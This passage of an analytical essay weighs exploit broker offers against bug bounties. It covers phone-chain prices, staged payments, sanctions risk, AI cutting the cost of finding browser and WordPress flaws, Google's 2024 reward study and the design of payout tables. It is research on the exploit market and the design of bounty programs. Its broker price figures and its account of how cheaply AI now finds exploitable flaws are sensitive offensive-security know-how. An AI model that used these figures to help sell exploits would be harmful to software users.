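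A bounty program pays once for a report, whereas a broker pays for a product its customers can use, which for the phone offers means a complete exploit chain. *What Is a Bug Worth?* reports that taking over an iPhone took about five components in 2015 and roughly ten by 2019, so someone with one iPhone flaw can't collect the $7 million. Split evenly over ten components, the offer is $700,000 each, though a component may be worth little until someone has the others. Google's record payment was for a chain of five flaws, or $121,000 per flaw.

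The broker's customers also want an exploit that works on whatever their targets use. A US agency offered Miller $80,000 for his Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version of Linux. They settled on $50,000 without that condition, so the guarantee was worth $30,000 to the buyer.

Exclusivity raises the price too. In 2024 a forum seller asked half a bitcoin, about $30,000, for a copy of an exploit for Fortinet's network security software, or one bitcoin to be the only buyer. Hacking Team paid the Russian developer Vitaliy Toropov $39,000 to $45,000 each for non-exclusive rights to three exploits for Adobe's Flash software. Toropov could sell them again, so he may have earned more from them.

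Buyers at the top of the market also expect maintenance, because any update to the target can break the exploit. In an example from *What Is a Bug Worth?*, a $7 million chain needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. If the seller pays for that over a two-year contract, the maintenance costs $4.8 million and leaves the seller $2.2 million, before the cost of finding the flaws. Someone who reports the same chain to Apple doesn't have to maintain it.

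Buyers who want only access, such as ransomware gangs, can often pay far less. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged state agencies $10,000 to $75,000 for each e-mail account it broke into, according to a US indictment described in *What Is a Bug Worth?* Access to an ordinary company's network mostly sells for $100 to $10,000, according to CNews' *Доступ к инфраструктуре компаний на теневом рынке можно купить за 100$* (2026).

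### A $2 million offer paid in stages

Finders rarely get the whole price at once. Maor Shwartz, who used to run a brokerage, explained his firm's terms at the Black Hat conference in 2019. The seller received the first part of the price after the buyer had tested the exploit, which took about two weeks, and the rest over three to six months. The firm charged companies a 17 percent commission and governments 15 percent. Hacking Team also paid in stages for one of Toropov's exploits, with half of the $45,000 up front and a quarter in each of the next two months. Staged payment lets the buyer stop paying if the software's maker fixes the flaw.

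Suppose a broker agrees to pay $2 million for a phone exploit. The finder gets $500,000 when the exploit passes the broker's tests and $250,000 at the end of each of the next six months, as long as nobody has fixed the flaw. If the chance of a fix is *q* each month, whether the maker finds the flaw itself or another finder reports it, the expected total is:

$500,000 + $250,000 × [(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … + (1 − *q*)⁶]

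With a 10 percent monthly chance of a fix, the sum in brackets is 4.22 and the expected total is about $1.55 million. The finder must first find a buyer. If that takes two months, the upper end of Miller's typical range, the exploit has an 81 percent chance of still working by then. If the broker's tests then reject one exploit in five, the offer is worth $1.55 million × 0.81 × 0.8, or about $1.01 million, on the day the finder starts looking.

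| Monthly chance of a fix | Expected payment once the broker accepts | Expected payment when the search for a buyer starts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.90 million | $1.46 million |
| 5% | $1.76 million | $1.27 million |
| 10% | $1.55 million | $1.01 million |
| 20% | $1.24 million | $0.63 million |

Now suppose the phone's maker would pay a $1.2 million bounty soon after a report, and the finder thinks there is a 90 percent chance of getting it. The bounty is then worth $1.08 million on average. That is more than the broker's $2 million offer is worth on average if the monthly chance of a fix is 10 percent, but not if it is 5 percent. Many people would also accept a lower average payment to avoid risk. With a 10 percent monthly chance of a fix, a finder who sells to the broker has a 34 percent chance of collecting the full $2 million and a 35 percent chance of getting nothing.

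On the same terms, Crowdfense's $7 million would be worth about $3.5 million if the monthly chance of a fix were 10 percent, and about $2.2 million, close to Apple's top award, if it were 20 percent. Faster payment also helps bounties compete, and Apple introduced flags with its 2025 increase so that finders can get awards sooner.

This calculation favors the broker by assuming that the finder gets the advertised price. If the broker bargained as hard as Hacking Team did over the Windows exploit, the finder would lose another 37 percent. But the calculation also works against the broker by leaving out that customers sometimes keep using an exploit after a fix exists and might keep paying for it.

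### Legal risk as part of the price

In February 2026 the US Treasury and State Department sanctioned Operation Zero's parent company and its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk. ForkLog attributes the decision to the broker's purchases from Williams and its policy of selling only outside NATO, in particular to state intelligence agencies. Americans generally may not do business with a sanctioned company, so an American finder cannot lawfully collect any of the $20 million. A finder elsewhere may have trouble getting a bank to accept the money.

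Payment in stages makes this risk worse. If the government sanctions a buyer three months after a sale, an American seller who has already handed over the exploit can't legally accept the remaining payments without a license.

A US court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The money he received works out to about $15,000 for each month of the sentence. His crime was selling trade secrets he had stolen from his employer, so the case doesn't show that someone who sells their own discovery to a lawful buyer faces similar punishment.

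Export rules further limit the choice of buyers. According to ForkLog, governments regulate the transfer of exploits much like that of conventional arms. Crowdfense, whose customers include the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, says it follows strict export rules. A finder may also need a license to sell to a foreign broker, and has to check before sending the exploit. *What Is a Bug Worth?* describes stricter Chinese rules from 2021 that send newly found flaws to a government ministry within 48 hours and restrict disclosure abroad. A finder in China may therefore have no lawful way to sell to Crowdfense.

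A lawful buyer can also become an embarrassment because, as ForkLog notes, a broker's status lasts only until its tools turn up in a scandal, such as spying on journalists. In 2021 the United States restricted NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware, and in 2024 it sanctioned the makers of a rival product, Predator.

A finder can subtract legal risk from the value of a broker's offer. In the $2 million example, if the finder faces a 3 percent chance of legal trouble and would pay $5 million to avoid that trouble, the offer is worth $150,000 less. That leaves about $860,000 when the monthly chance of a fix is 10 percent. A finder who reports to a bounty program whose rules clearly permit the research avoids most of that deduction.

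### What AI has done to prices so far

Nobody has published a set of exploit sale prices from before and after the powerful AI models of 2026. The evidence consists of brokers' offers, forum asking prices and the cost of finding flaws, and it differs by target.

Advertised prices for phone exploits have not fallen. Crowdfense's top offers were the same in 2026 as in 2024, and Apple's top award was still $2 million in August. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that rising broker offers show AI hasn't made the most valuable flaws cheaper. AISLE sells AI security tools, and the increases it relies on, such as those of 2016 and 2019, came long before AI could find such flaws. Crowdfense's unchanged offers could mean that AI has had no effect, or that the broker has not updated its price list.

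AI could also reduce what finders earn without changing the advertised price. d'Antoine (2026) argues in *Introducing the Half-Day* that a secret exploit for software that AI models search heavily is only a "half-day". It is worth as much as any zero-day at first, but its owner must assume that someone else will soon find the same flaw. In the $2 million example, raising the monthly chance of a fix from 2 to 20 percent cuts the value to the finder from $1.46 million to $0.63 million. d'Antoine, who runs Margin Research, which works in offensive security, gives no prices, so the size of the effect is conjecture.

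MacRumors reports that Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 flaws, some of them credited to Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools, which is some sign that phone fixes are coming faster. If those fixes broke exploits that governments were using, the governments would need replacements, which could push brokers' offers up even while each exploit lasted for less time. Apple has also capped open reports in its bounty program, and according to Ticong it can pause an individual researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated unchecked AI submissions. d'Antoine cites a pause in the program itself as a sign of strain, but Apple did not pause it.

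The cost of finding browser flaws has dropped much more clearly than any price for them. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven AI models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The best model available eight months earlier had spent 25 hours and $350 without finding it. A model found it for $43 in July 2026, and in September another took 13 minutes and $4.24. Xint sells a tool for this work, and its researchers already knew the flaw was there, so the figures leave out failed searches. To earn Crowdfense's $1.5 million for Chrome on a desktop, a seller also needs the rest of the exploit chain. Still, extra supply has lowered offers before. In 2019 Zerodium cut its price for iPhone exploits that need one click from the victim from $1.5 million to $1 million, and blamed oversupply.

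Prices seem most likely to fall first for web software. Crowdfense lists $500,000 for an exploit that runs code on a WordPress site, and in May 2026 a forum seller asked $105,000 for one. Two months later, Searchlight Cyber found such a flaw with about $25 of computing. A buyer who expects to do the same for even a few thousand dollars has no reason to pay $500,000. Antipov reports that 15 percent of the advertisements BI.ZONE studied concerned WordPress, mostly its plugins, and that one seller offered seven flaws together. Bundling would be consistent with falling prices, but Antipov gives no prices to confirm it.

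Prices for network equipment exploits could move the other way. Crowdfense offers $100,000 for an exploit against a Cisco or Fortinet device, which TrendAI considers cheap for the access it gives. AI should make these flaws easier to find. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that the makers of this equipment have invested less in defenses than Apple and Google. If fixes also arrive slowly, each exploit would keep its value for longer, but it is unclear whether that would outweigh the extra supply.

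Exploits for flaws that are already public are probably the most exposed to competition from AI. In a single post, one forum seller asked $10,000 for an exploit of a known Windows flaw and $150,000 for an exploit of a secret one. Fuentes and Lee found that over 70 percent of the exploits buyers requested were for flaws more than two years old, and that most buyers who named a price would pay at least $5,000. *What Is a Bug Worth?* reports that a research system called CVE-Genie reproduced 51 percent of a set of recent public flaws at an average of $2.77 each. Building an exploit that works every time is harder than reproducing a flaw, but $5,000 would pay for many attempts.

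Broker prices depend on demand as well as supply. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, so attackers were not yet using an unusual number before the strongest models appeared. By September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. If attackers use more exploits but each one works for less time, brokers could buy more of them at lower prices.

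## Whether higher payouts change the choice to sell or disclose

Software owners sometimes raise their bounties to compete with brokers. A higher bounty might bring in more or better reports without persuading anyone to turn down a buyer. An owner can track the number and quality of its reports, but its records don't show what finders sold elsewhere.

### Google's 2024 increase

The best evidence on the number and quality of reports comes from Google. In July 2024 its main bounty program raised the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its least important applications almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the six months after the change with the 18 months before it. Their data cover 957 distinct bugs from 487 finders. Their comparison group was 367 bugs from two other Google programs whose posted rewards stayed the same. They excluded bugs from special grants and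 in-person events.

The program received 35.4 bugs a month before the increase and 48.3 after it, a rise of 37 percent, while the comparison programs gained 11 percent. To test whether the higher rewards caused the rise, the researchers fitted one trend line to the months before July and another to the months after, then measured the jump between them. The jump was about 13 bugs a month, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, so there may have been no jump. A test of whether the trend became steeper was also inconclusive. Six months is a short period for such tests, and someone who began searching in July might have found nothing until the autumn.

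The change was much clearer for the most valuable bugs. Tier 0 is Google's label for systems where a flaw could have global impact. The program received six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. The number of reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good, which the researchers call high-merit, rose from 27 to 34 even though the second period was a third as long.

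The table gives each group's elasticity, which is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling the payment brings 20 percent more bugs.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Tier 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
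| High merit | 1.5 | 5.7 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | About 10 | About 16 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

The intervals are wide because the counts are small. Another version of the paper reports an elasticity of 1.34 for high-merit bugs and 0.24 for severe ones. Severity improved much less than tier or merit. The program received more severe bugs, but they made up only a slightly larger share of the total, and tests found no clear change in July.

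The average payment is also an awkward measure of price, because it rises whenever finders report better bugs. In the comparison programs it rose 76 percent with no change in the posted rewards. If the calculation for Tier 0 used the top posted reward, which rose 222 percent, the elasticity would be about 4 instead of 7.24, which is still a very strong response.

Relabeling could explain part of the Tier 0 gain. When Google redrew its reward table in July 2024, the top column changed from applications that let an attacker take over a Google account to Tier 0 domains and flaws with global impact. If reviewers sorted bugs differently afterwards, they might have put some of the 20 in a lower tier a year earlier. The rise in high-merit reports doesn't depend on those columns, though it does depend on the reviewers' judgment.

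Each additional bug cost Google about $11,500. Multiplying the number of bugs by the average payment gives monthly spending of about $53,000 before the payout increase and $202,000 after it. Part of the extra money went to bugs that Google would have received anyway.

### Who found the extra bugs

Newcomers found most of the additional bugs. People who had reported to the program before July 2024 found no more bugs overall than in earlier periods, but they found more Tier 0 and high-merit ones. So they seem to have shifted their effort toward the flaws that now paid more.

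Wang and colleagues found that the number of people sending Google their first report did not rise noticeably, but a small group of newcomers was unusually productive. Most newcomers never find a bug, so attracting a few excellent ones matters more than attracting many. The study does not count invalid reports, but the steady number of newcomers suggests that higher rewards did not greatly increase them in 2024. Higher rewards might do so now that writing a report takes almost no effort.

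Few of the newcomers came from Google's two comparison programs. Some may have come from other companies' programs, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

When Wang and colleagues removed bugs in Google's cloud products, leaving 500 bugs from 266 finders, the total no longer rose, but the numbers of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs still did. Cloud products supplied roughly 40 percent of the program's bugs before Google gave them a separate program, with its own publicity, in October 2024. The main analysis combines both programs. A large grant in December 2024 may have hidden some of the effect on the total, because it drew top finders away from their usual work and the study excludes the bugs they found under it.

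In 2025 the total kept growing, but the number of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off toward the end of the study period, which ended in September. Finders may have already found the easier ones. AI tools were also spreading and other companies were raising their rewards, so any change after 2024 is hard to attribute to Google's new prices.

### Why finders on HackerOne seem to care less about price

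Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied bounty programs on HackerOne from August 2014 to January 2020, using more than 3,800 monthly observations and over 50,000 valid reports. For the median program, which received four valid reports a month, they estimated that the number of valid reports has an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 with respect to bounty size, so doubling its bounties would add about half a report a month. They concluded that finders mostly work for reasons other than money and that companies with small budgets can still benefit from a bounty program.

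Their figure is probably too low, as they acknowledge. They had no data on the severity of the flaws or on how much software each program covered. They used statistical methods to separate cause from effect for some factors, such as how quickly a company fixes flaws, but not for the bounty. If a program raises its bounties because reports are drying up, the data will show high pay alongside few reports. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if small companies believe that small bounties work, although the data set is far larger than any that outsiders could have used.

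Still, the estimate for all reports almost matches Google's 0.21. Sridhar and Ng could not count the best reports separately, and Google's finders responded strongly to higher payouts for those reports. Suppose a program receives 99 ordinary reports and one excellent report a month, and doubling its bounties brings 10 percent more ordinary reports and five times as many excellent ones. The program now receives about 114 reports a month, so the overall elasticity is 0.14, even though excellent reports have risen from one to five.

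This pattern makes sense if excellent flaws take much longer to find. A student who spends an evening on a website to learn something will do it whether the reward is $300 or $600. Suppose a specialist values an hour at $100 and needs 300 hours for a serious attempt at a Tier 0 flaw, so the attempt costs $30,000. A reward of $31,337 makes it worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 96 percent. With a reward of $101,010, a 30 percent chance is enough.

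HackerOne's program managers told Sridhar and Ng that new finders want exposure and care little about price, while the best finders have other opportunities and do respond to it.

### More reports don't mean fewer sales

After Google raised its rewards, it received three more Tier 0 bugs per month. The finders might otherwise have searched another company's software, spent the time on something else or sold the flaws to a broker. Google's records would look the same in each case. Wang and colleagues list broker offers among the influences they couldn't measure, and they know of no research on how finders move between buyers.

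Higher bounties can also protect users even if no seller switches to disclosure, because honest finders search harder and find more flaws before attackers do. Kannan and Telang's model included this effect, and so does Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang's *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024). Oyama and colleagues keep the number of attackers fixed in their version of the 2024 model. They justify this partly by noting that criminals' prices are similar to bounties, so an attacker would gain little by switching. We can't tell from any of these models how many sellers a bounty would persuade to disclose.

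Sridhar and Ng found a hint that finders hold back flaws that criminals would pay for. Programs in finance received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than those in most other industries, and programs in retail about 1.4 fewer. Healthcare programs seemed to receive 4.6 fewer, though that estimate is very uncertain. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, has suggested that this is because flaws in a bank are easier to turn into money than flaws in a social network. But banks may also have fewer flaws to report because they spend more on security, so a lack of reports doesn't necessarily mean that finders are selling flaws or keeping quiet about them.

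### Prices on a criminal forum

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) compares bounties with what criminals charge. Allodi spent about six months building a credible identity to get into a Russian forum, then collected advertisements posted there from 2010 to 2017. He found 89 exploits for 57 flaws in software from Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle. Exploits sold on their own mostly cost between $150 and $8,000, with a median of about $2,000. An earlier study that Allodi cites found that Google was paying $1,000 or less for most flaws in Chrome.

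The forum seller's advantage may be larger than those prices suggest, because five sales of the same exploit at $2,000 bring in $10,000.

However, the sellers on this forum weren't choosing between a sale and a bounty, because Allodi chose to study flaws that were already public, and nobody could still claim a reward for reporting them. Half of the newly offered stand-alone exploits appeared within 75 days of the flaw's publication. Turning a published flaw into an exploit is different work from discovering one, and someone could collect a bounty for a flaw and then sell an exploit for it after publication. Secret flaws were rare on the forum. In a sample of 50 posts, Allodi found one advertisement for a zero-day and no sign that anyone had bought it.

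The forum data are more useful for judging whether making exploits expensive reduces attacks. After accounting for a flaw's severity and the amount of discussion on the forum, Allodi found that each doubling of a package's price was associated with roughly half the odds that the security company Symantec had detected attacks using an exploit in it. If bounties removed enough flaws to make exploits scarcer and more expensive, criminals might use fewer of them. But Symantec had detected attacks with all but 12 of the 78 exploits in that analysis, and a correlation based on so few cases can't show that price was the reason.

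### What finders and sellers say about their choices

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 56 finders to identify the factors that matter to them, had 159 rate each factor's importance, and interviewed 24. Money was the top-rated benefit of bounty work, but only by a small margin. The scores imply that a randomly chosen finder would rate money above learning 53 percent of the time, and above helping to make software safer 75 percent of the time.

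The finders' biggest complaint was slow or missing replies, followed by rewards and verdicts that fell short of what they expected. One interviewee said that frustrating programs make exploiting flaws more attractive. Two said they might not report a possible flaw if they expected an argument about whether it was in scope. A program that replies quickly and pays what it promised might therefore receive some reports it would otherwise lose, without raising its payouts.

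Finders who don't report a flaw may stay silent rather than sell it. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 leading finders, nearly a quarter of whom had held back a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. Raising bounties wouldn't have helped where the company had no bounty program, but a clear promise not to sue might have.

These surveys provide little evidence about exploit sellers. Akgul and colleagues recruited through bounty hunters' chat channels and by messaging people who had published reports, so anyone who had given up on bounties to sell full-time was unlikely to take part. Only 12 of the 159 respondents to the rating survey reported earning $75,000 or more a year from bounties, and someone who earns $500 a year from small website flaws has probably never had an offer from a broker.

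The sellers who have spoken publicly, such as Miller and Sims, are a few people who were free to talk. Their accounts can show that a particular obstacle to a sale exists, but not how many sellers would accept a bounty of a given size.

### An insider's sale

Peter Williams's sales to Operation Zero are unusually well documented, but he was selling exploits stolen from his employer, not choosing between a broker and a bounty for flaws he had found. His employer was Trenchant, a unit of the defense contractor L3Harris. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty to Selling Stolen Trade Secrets to Russian Broker*, he took the exploits over three years, and the company had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, adds that he had earlier worked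 for Australia's signals intelligence agency.

A larger bounty would probably not have tempted him, because to claim it he would have had to explain to the software's maker, under his own name, how he got a flaw that belonged to his employer. Operation Zero also paid him for "follow-on support", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*, which reports a $35 million loss for his employer. His $1.3 million was less than 4 percent of that.

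The case shows that a buyer's secrecy rules can fail even when a trusted employee holds the exploit. Tighter controls at Trenchant might have prevented the theft. A bounty could have helped only by leading someone else to report the same flaws, so that the stolen exploits stopped working.

### Visible thefts in decentralized finance

Researchers can observe both choices more easily in decentralized finance, which consists of programs that hold and move money on public networks such as Ethereum. When someone exploits a flaw to steal from one of these programs, everybody can see the money leave. Researchers can therefore count thefts as well as reports, which is impossible when a government uses a phone exploit in secret.

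Some of these projects set their top bounty as a share of the money a flaw puts at risk. Suppose a program holds $50 million and offers 10 percent, or $5 million. A thief who takes everything may fail to launder much of it or lose it to seizure. If thieves keep 30 percent on average, theft is worth $15 million before counting the risk of prison. A finder would report the flaw only if avoiding a crime and its consequences were worth more than $10 million to them. Many people would refuse to steal at any price, so the bounty matters mainly to the undecided. If the bounty has a $5 million cap and the program grows to hold $500 million, the gap between the theft's value and the bounty widens to $145 million.

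Wormhole, a service that moves money between such networks, had one flaw exploited and another reported in February 2022. A thief took about $320 million and did not accept Wormhole's offer of $10 million to return the money and explain the flaw. Later that month, another finder reported a different flaw and received $10 million. The comparison is imperfect because the thief already had the money when Wormhole made the offer.

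Projects that hold more money offer larger bounties and also attract more thieves, so simply comparing projects would make large bounties look harmful. A better study would follow each project before and after it changed its bounty, account for how much money it held, and exclude thefts that used stolen passwords instead of flaws. Even then, the results might not apply to phones or browsers, because an exploit writer can often sell a phone flaw lawfully to a broker, whereas draining a financial program is a crime almost everywhere.

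### A study that could detect diverted flaws

For flaws that brokers want, researchers would need records from a buyer as well as from the software's owner. A government that buys exploits could provide its own records or require its brokers, in their contracts, to provide theirs. For each product, the buyer would report how many exploits finders offered each month, what it paid and when each one stopped working. It would not have to reveal how any exploit works.

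The owner would choose about 20 products or kinds of flaw that brokers want, then triple the bounty for a randomly chosen half for a year. Comparing the two halves would help separate several explanations that look alike in the owner's records.

| Effect of the higher bounty | Reports to the owner | Exploits offered to the buyer | Life of exploits already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers switch to the bounty | Rise | Fall | Little change |
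| Honest finders search harder | Rise | Little change at first | Shorter |
| The buyer raises its prices to keep its sellers | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Suppose reports on the products with higher bounties rise from 4 to 12 a month, while offers to the buyer fall from 10 to 7 for those products and stay at 10 for the others. That would suggest about three of the eight extra reports would otherwise have been offered to this buyer. Some of the other five might otherwise have gone to a different broker, so records from several buyers would give a better estimate.

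The study would need a buyer that receives many offers. With ten offers a month in each half, a 30 percent fall means 84 offers over the year instead of 120. That gap of 36 is about two and a half times the typical random variation, so the study would probably detect it. With only two offers a month, the totals would be about 17 and 24, and chance alone could easily produce the difference.

Counting attacks would be weaker evidence than the buyer's records. If ten of the 90 zero-days Google counted in 2025 affected one product, and a higher bounty cut the number to seven the next year, nobody could distinguish the drop from chance. Some attacks also go unnoticed for years, and a government may keep using exploits it bought before the bounty rose.

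Finders could also distort the comparison by switching products. Someone who had been selling flaws in a product with an unchanged bounty might start searching one with a higher bounty, which would reduce offers to the buyer for both. The researchers should therefore compare each half with its own previous year as well as with the other half. They should also ask the buyer for total offers, including those for products outside the study.

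A survey that reached sellers could also show why they sold. People may not admit to selling exploits, but researchers can ask in a way that hides each person's answer. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have spoken at a conference", and say how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have sold a flaw to a broker". The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of respondents who have sold a flaw to a broker.

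With 1,000 respondents, this method would be accurate only to within about 12 percentage points. If 5 percent of bounty hunters had sold a flaw, the survey couldn't distinguish that from none. It would work better at conferences on exploit writing, where the share might be 30 percent. The researchers could show each person a broker's offer paid in stages beside a bounty paid quickly, varying the amounts at random, and ask which they would take. The answers would be hypothetical but would give an owner a first estimate of how large a bounty has to be before sellers say they would switch.

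## Setting the payout table, or ending cash rewards

Owners have to set prices without waiting for such a study. They also have to decide whom to pay when several people find the same flaw, whether the money would do more good spent on something else, and whether to pay at all.

### Paying more for rare flaws and less for common ones

GitHub used to publish a range of payments for each severity level. For reports submitted on or after July 27, 2026, it publishes a single amount instead, because the ranges left finders unsure what to expect and took up staff time. Invited finders earn at least three times as much as everyone else for a flaw of the same severity.

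| Severity | Public program | Invited finders |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

One critical flaw is also enough to earn an invitation, so a newcomer's first is worth more than the $10,000.

In November, OpenAI raised its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws, and the midpoints of the ranges more than quadrupled on average, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns a base of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, which bonuses can raise to $172,000. OpenAI already offered $100,000 before the change, so the increase in the top payout comes from the bonuses, which include a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty program.

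The multiplier pays finders to do work that the owner would otherwise do. In the example program, a finder with a suspected flaw that has a 5 percent chance of being real would test it before sending it if a proven report paid about 1.6 times the usual bounty. OpenAI also pays the difference on bounties it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement. Without this back pay, a finder who expected an increase would have a reason to delay reporting a flaw until the increase took effect.

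Cutting the reward for common flaws saves money and discourages weak reports. Suppose learning of a low-severity flaw is worth $1,000 to the example program's owner, before subtracting the bounty.

| Bounty for a low-severity flaw | Finders send a report above this chance | The owner should check it above this chance |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.4% | 18% |
| $250 | 0.8% | 12% |
| $100 | 2% | 10% |
| $22 | 9% | 9% |

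Halving the bounty from $500 to $250 doubles the probability of a real flaw at which a report is worth sending, but the probability at which it is worth the owner's time to check is still 15 times higher. The two are equal only when the bounty falls to about $22, and few people would confirm and write up a real flaw for that. A $250 bounty with a $32 deposit would also make them equal while still rewarding honest finders. Neither change affects someone who calls every report critical in the hope of the top reward.

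If *V* is what the flaw is worth to the owner before the bounty, the owner's threshold divided by the finder's is:

(*k* / *c*) × *B* / (*V* − *B*)

The gap between the owner's and the finder's thresholds therefore depends on the share of a flaw's value that the owner pays out. With a checking cost of $90 and a sending cost of $2, paying half the value makes the owner's threshold 45 times the finder's, whether the bounty is $500 for a $1,000 flaw or $100,000 for a $200,000 one. Paying a tenth makes it five times the finder's. An owner who raises its top rewards without raising the cost of claiming them will attract more hopeless reports of critical flaws, so proof of exploit matters most for those reports.

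Reward increases belong at the top of the payout table. Wang and colleagues found that the extra money at Google drew mainly rare and valuable bugs, and AI tools have made common flaws easy to find, for the software's owner as well as for bounty hunters.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) describes a reward that grows steadily to compensate for each new flaw being harder to find than the last. This gives a finder a reason to wait, but the risk that someone else will report the flaw first limits how long. If a $2,000 reward grows by $400 a month, waiting a month is worthwhile only if that risk is below 17 percent. A new AI model can suddenly make hard flaws easy to find, so the owner would also need to lower the reward when one comes out. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a mathematical model of bounty programs, identifies cases in which an owner should lower its bounty as more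 finders join.

### When many finders report the same flaw

How often two people find the same flaw depends on who is looking and for how long. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the research institute RAND studied about 200 exploits that their owners had kept secret. Outsiders rediscovered less than 1 percent of the flaws in a typical 90 days and about 40 percent over 14 years. Both figures fit a steady rate of about 0.9 percent every 90 days.

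*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), a Harvard Belfer Center study of more than 2,600 flaws, estimates that a second party finds 15 to 20 percent of flaws within a year. Its bug records came from popular software that many people search for flaws, which probably explains much of the difference from RAND's result. Someone who wants to keep an exploit also has reason to choose a flaw that others will miss.

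Bounty programs see far more repetition. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30 to 40 percent of submissions before the AI surge. The share of flaws found more than once can be much lower. If 100 reports include 35 duplicates, and all 35 concern the same five flaws, then finders have rediscovered only five of the 65 flaws, or 8 percent. An owner measuring its own rediscovery rate should also ignore repeat reports from the same person, as *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) does for Chromium and Firefox.

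I know of no comparable measurement since the AI models of 2026, though maintainers report the change.

*High-Quality Chaos* describes curl receiving duplicates so alike in their details that two people could not have written them independently. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg attributes this to shared tools, as Lee does at HackerOne. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* (2026) that people who search with the same models also miss the same flaws. HackerOne has an interest in this argument because it sells access to human finders, but the argument is consistent with the duplicates curl received.

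Shared tools can greatly increase duplicate reports. Suppose a product has 50 flaws and five finders each find ten at random. Together they send 50 reports and cover about 34 flaws, so a third of the reports are duplicates. If they all use a tool that leads them to the same five flaws, and each then finds five more at random, they cover only about 25 flaws and half of the reports are duplicates.

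Adding finders makes this worse. Ten independent finders would send 100 reports and find 45 of the 50 flaws, but if five of them searched a second product of the same size, the ten would find 67 flaws. When Covid brought many new finders to a bounty platform, submissions rose, and Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues concluded that finders would have discovered many more unique flaws if more companies had opened programs at the same time. An owner with several products can spread finders out by rotating higher rewards among its products. It can also invite fewer people, though Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer (2025), in *Bug Bounty Platform Openness*, note that a smaller group sends fewer reports.

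The usual rule, which pays only the first valid report, rewards speed. Suppose five equally quick finders each have the same AI-generated candidate, with a 5 percent chance of being real. Each has a one in five chance of being first, so sending it unchecked is worth about $18 on average, while spending $60 to check it first would lose $40. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) argues that the rule discourages detailed reports, because someone else may submit a less detailed one first.

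An owner could instead split the bounty among everyone who reports the flaw within, say, three days. Code4rena's contests already divide awards this way. Five finders would get $400 each, the same as their average under the usual rule, but nobody would lose money by taking two days to check. The owner would have to verify identities, because a finder who reported from two accounts would collect $667 instead of $400. Friends could still share a flaw and each report it, and the owner would have to read every report.

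Bugcrowd recommends a different test in *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates*. The owner should pay for an in-scope finding of a kind the program rewards if it leads the owner to change its code. A later report that exposes a flaw in the first fix would earn a bounty, but a repeat report of the original flaw would not.

Whatever the rule on duplicates, ignoring them seems to be a mistake. Maintainers interviewed for *How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024) said that silence makes another copy more likely, and one described four or five people reporting the same bug at about the same time. But *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* finds that policies that reduce duplicates can also leave the owner worse off, so an owner should watch what else changes when duplicates fall.

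### A closed period after a release

Reports bunch together when new code appears. Stenberg describes people using AI tools to search each new set of curl fixes for similar mistakes as soon as the project announces them. An owner could refuse to pay for flaws in new code for the first two weeks and scan the code during that time. If a release drew 100 reports of ten flaws that the scan would also find, the example program would save $20,000 in bounties, plus up to $9,000 in checking if people stopped sending the reports.

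The owner should still accept reports in those two weeks, but pay only for critical ones, because attackers can search the new code from the first day. Scanning the code before release would be better still, since the owner could fix the easy flaws before anyone else saw them.

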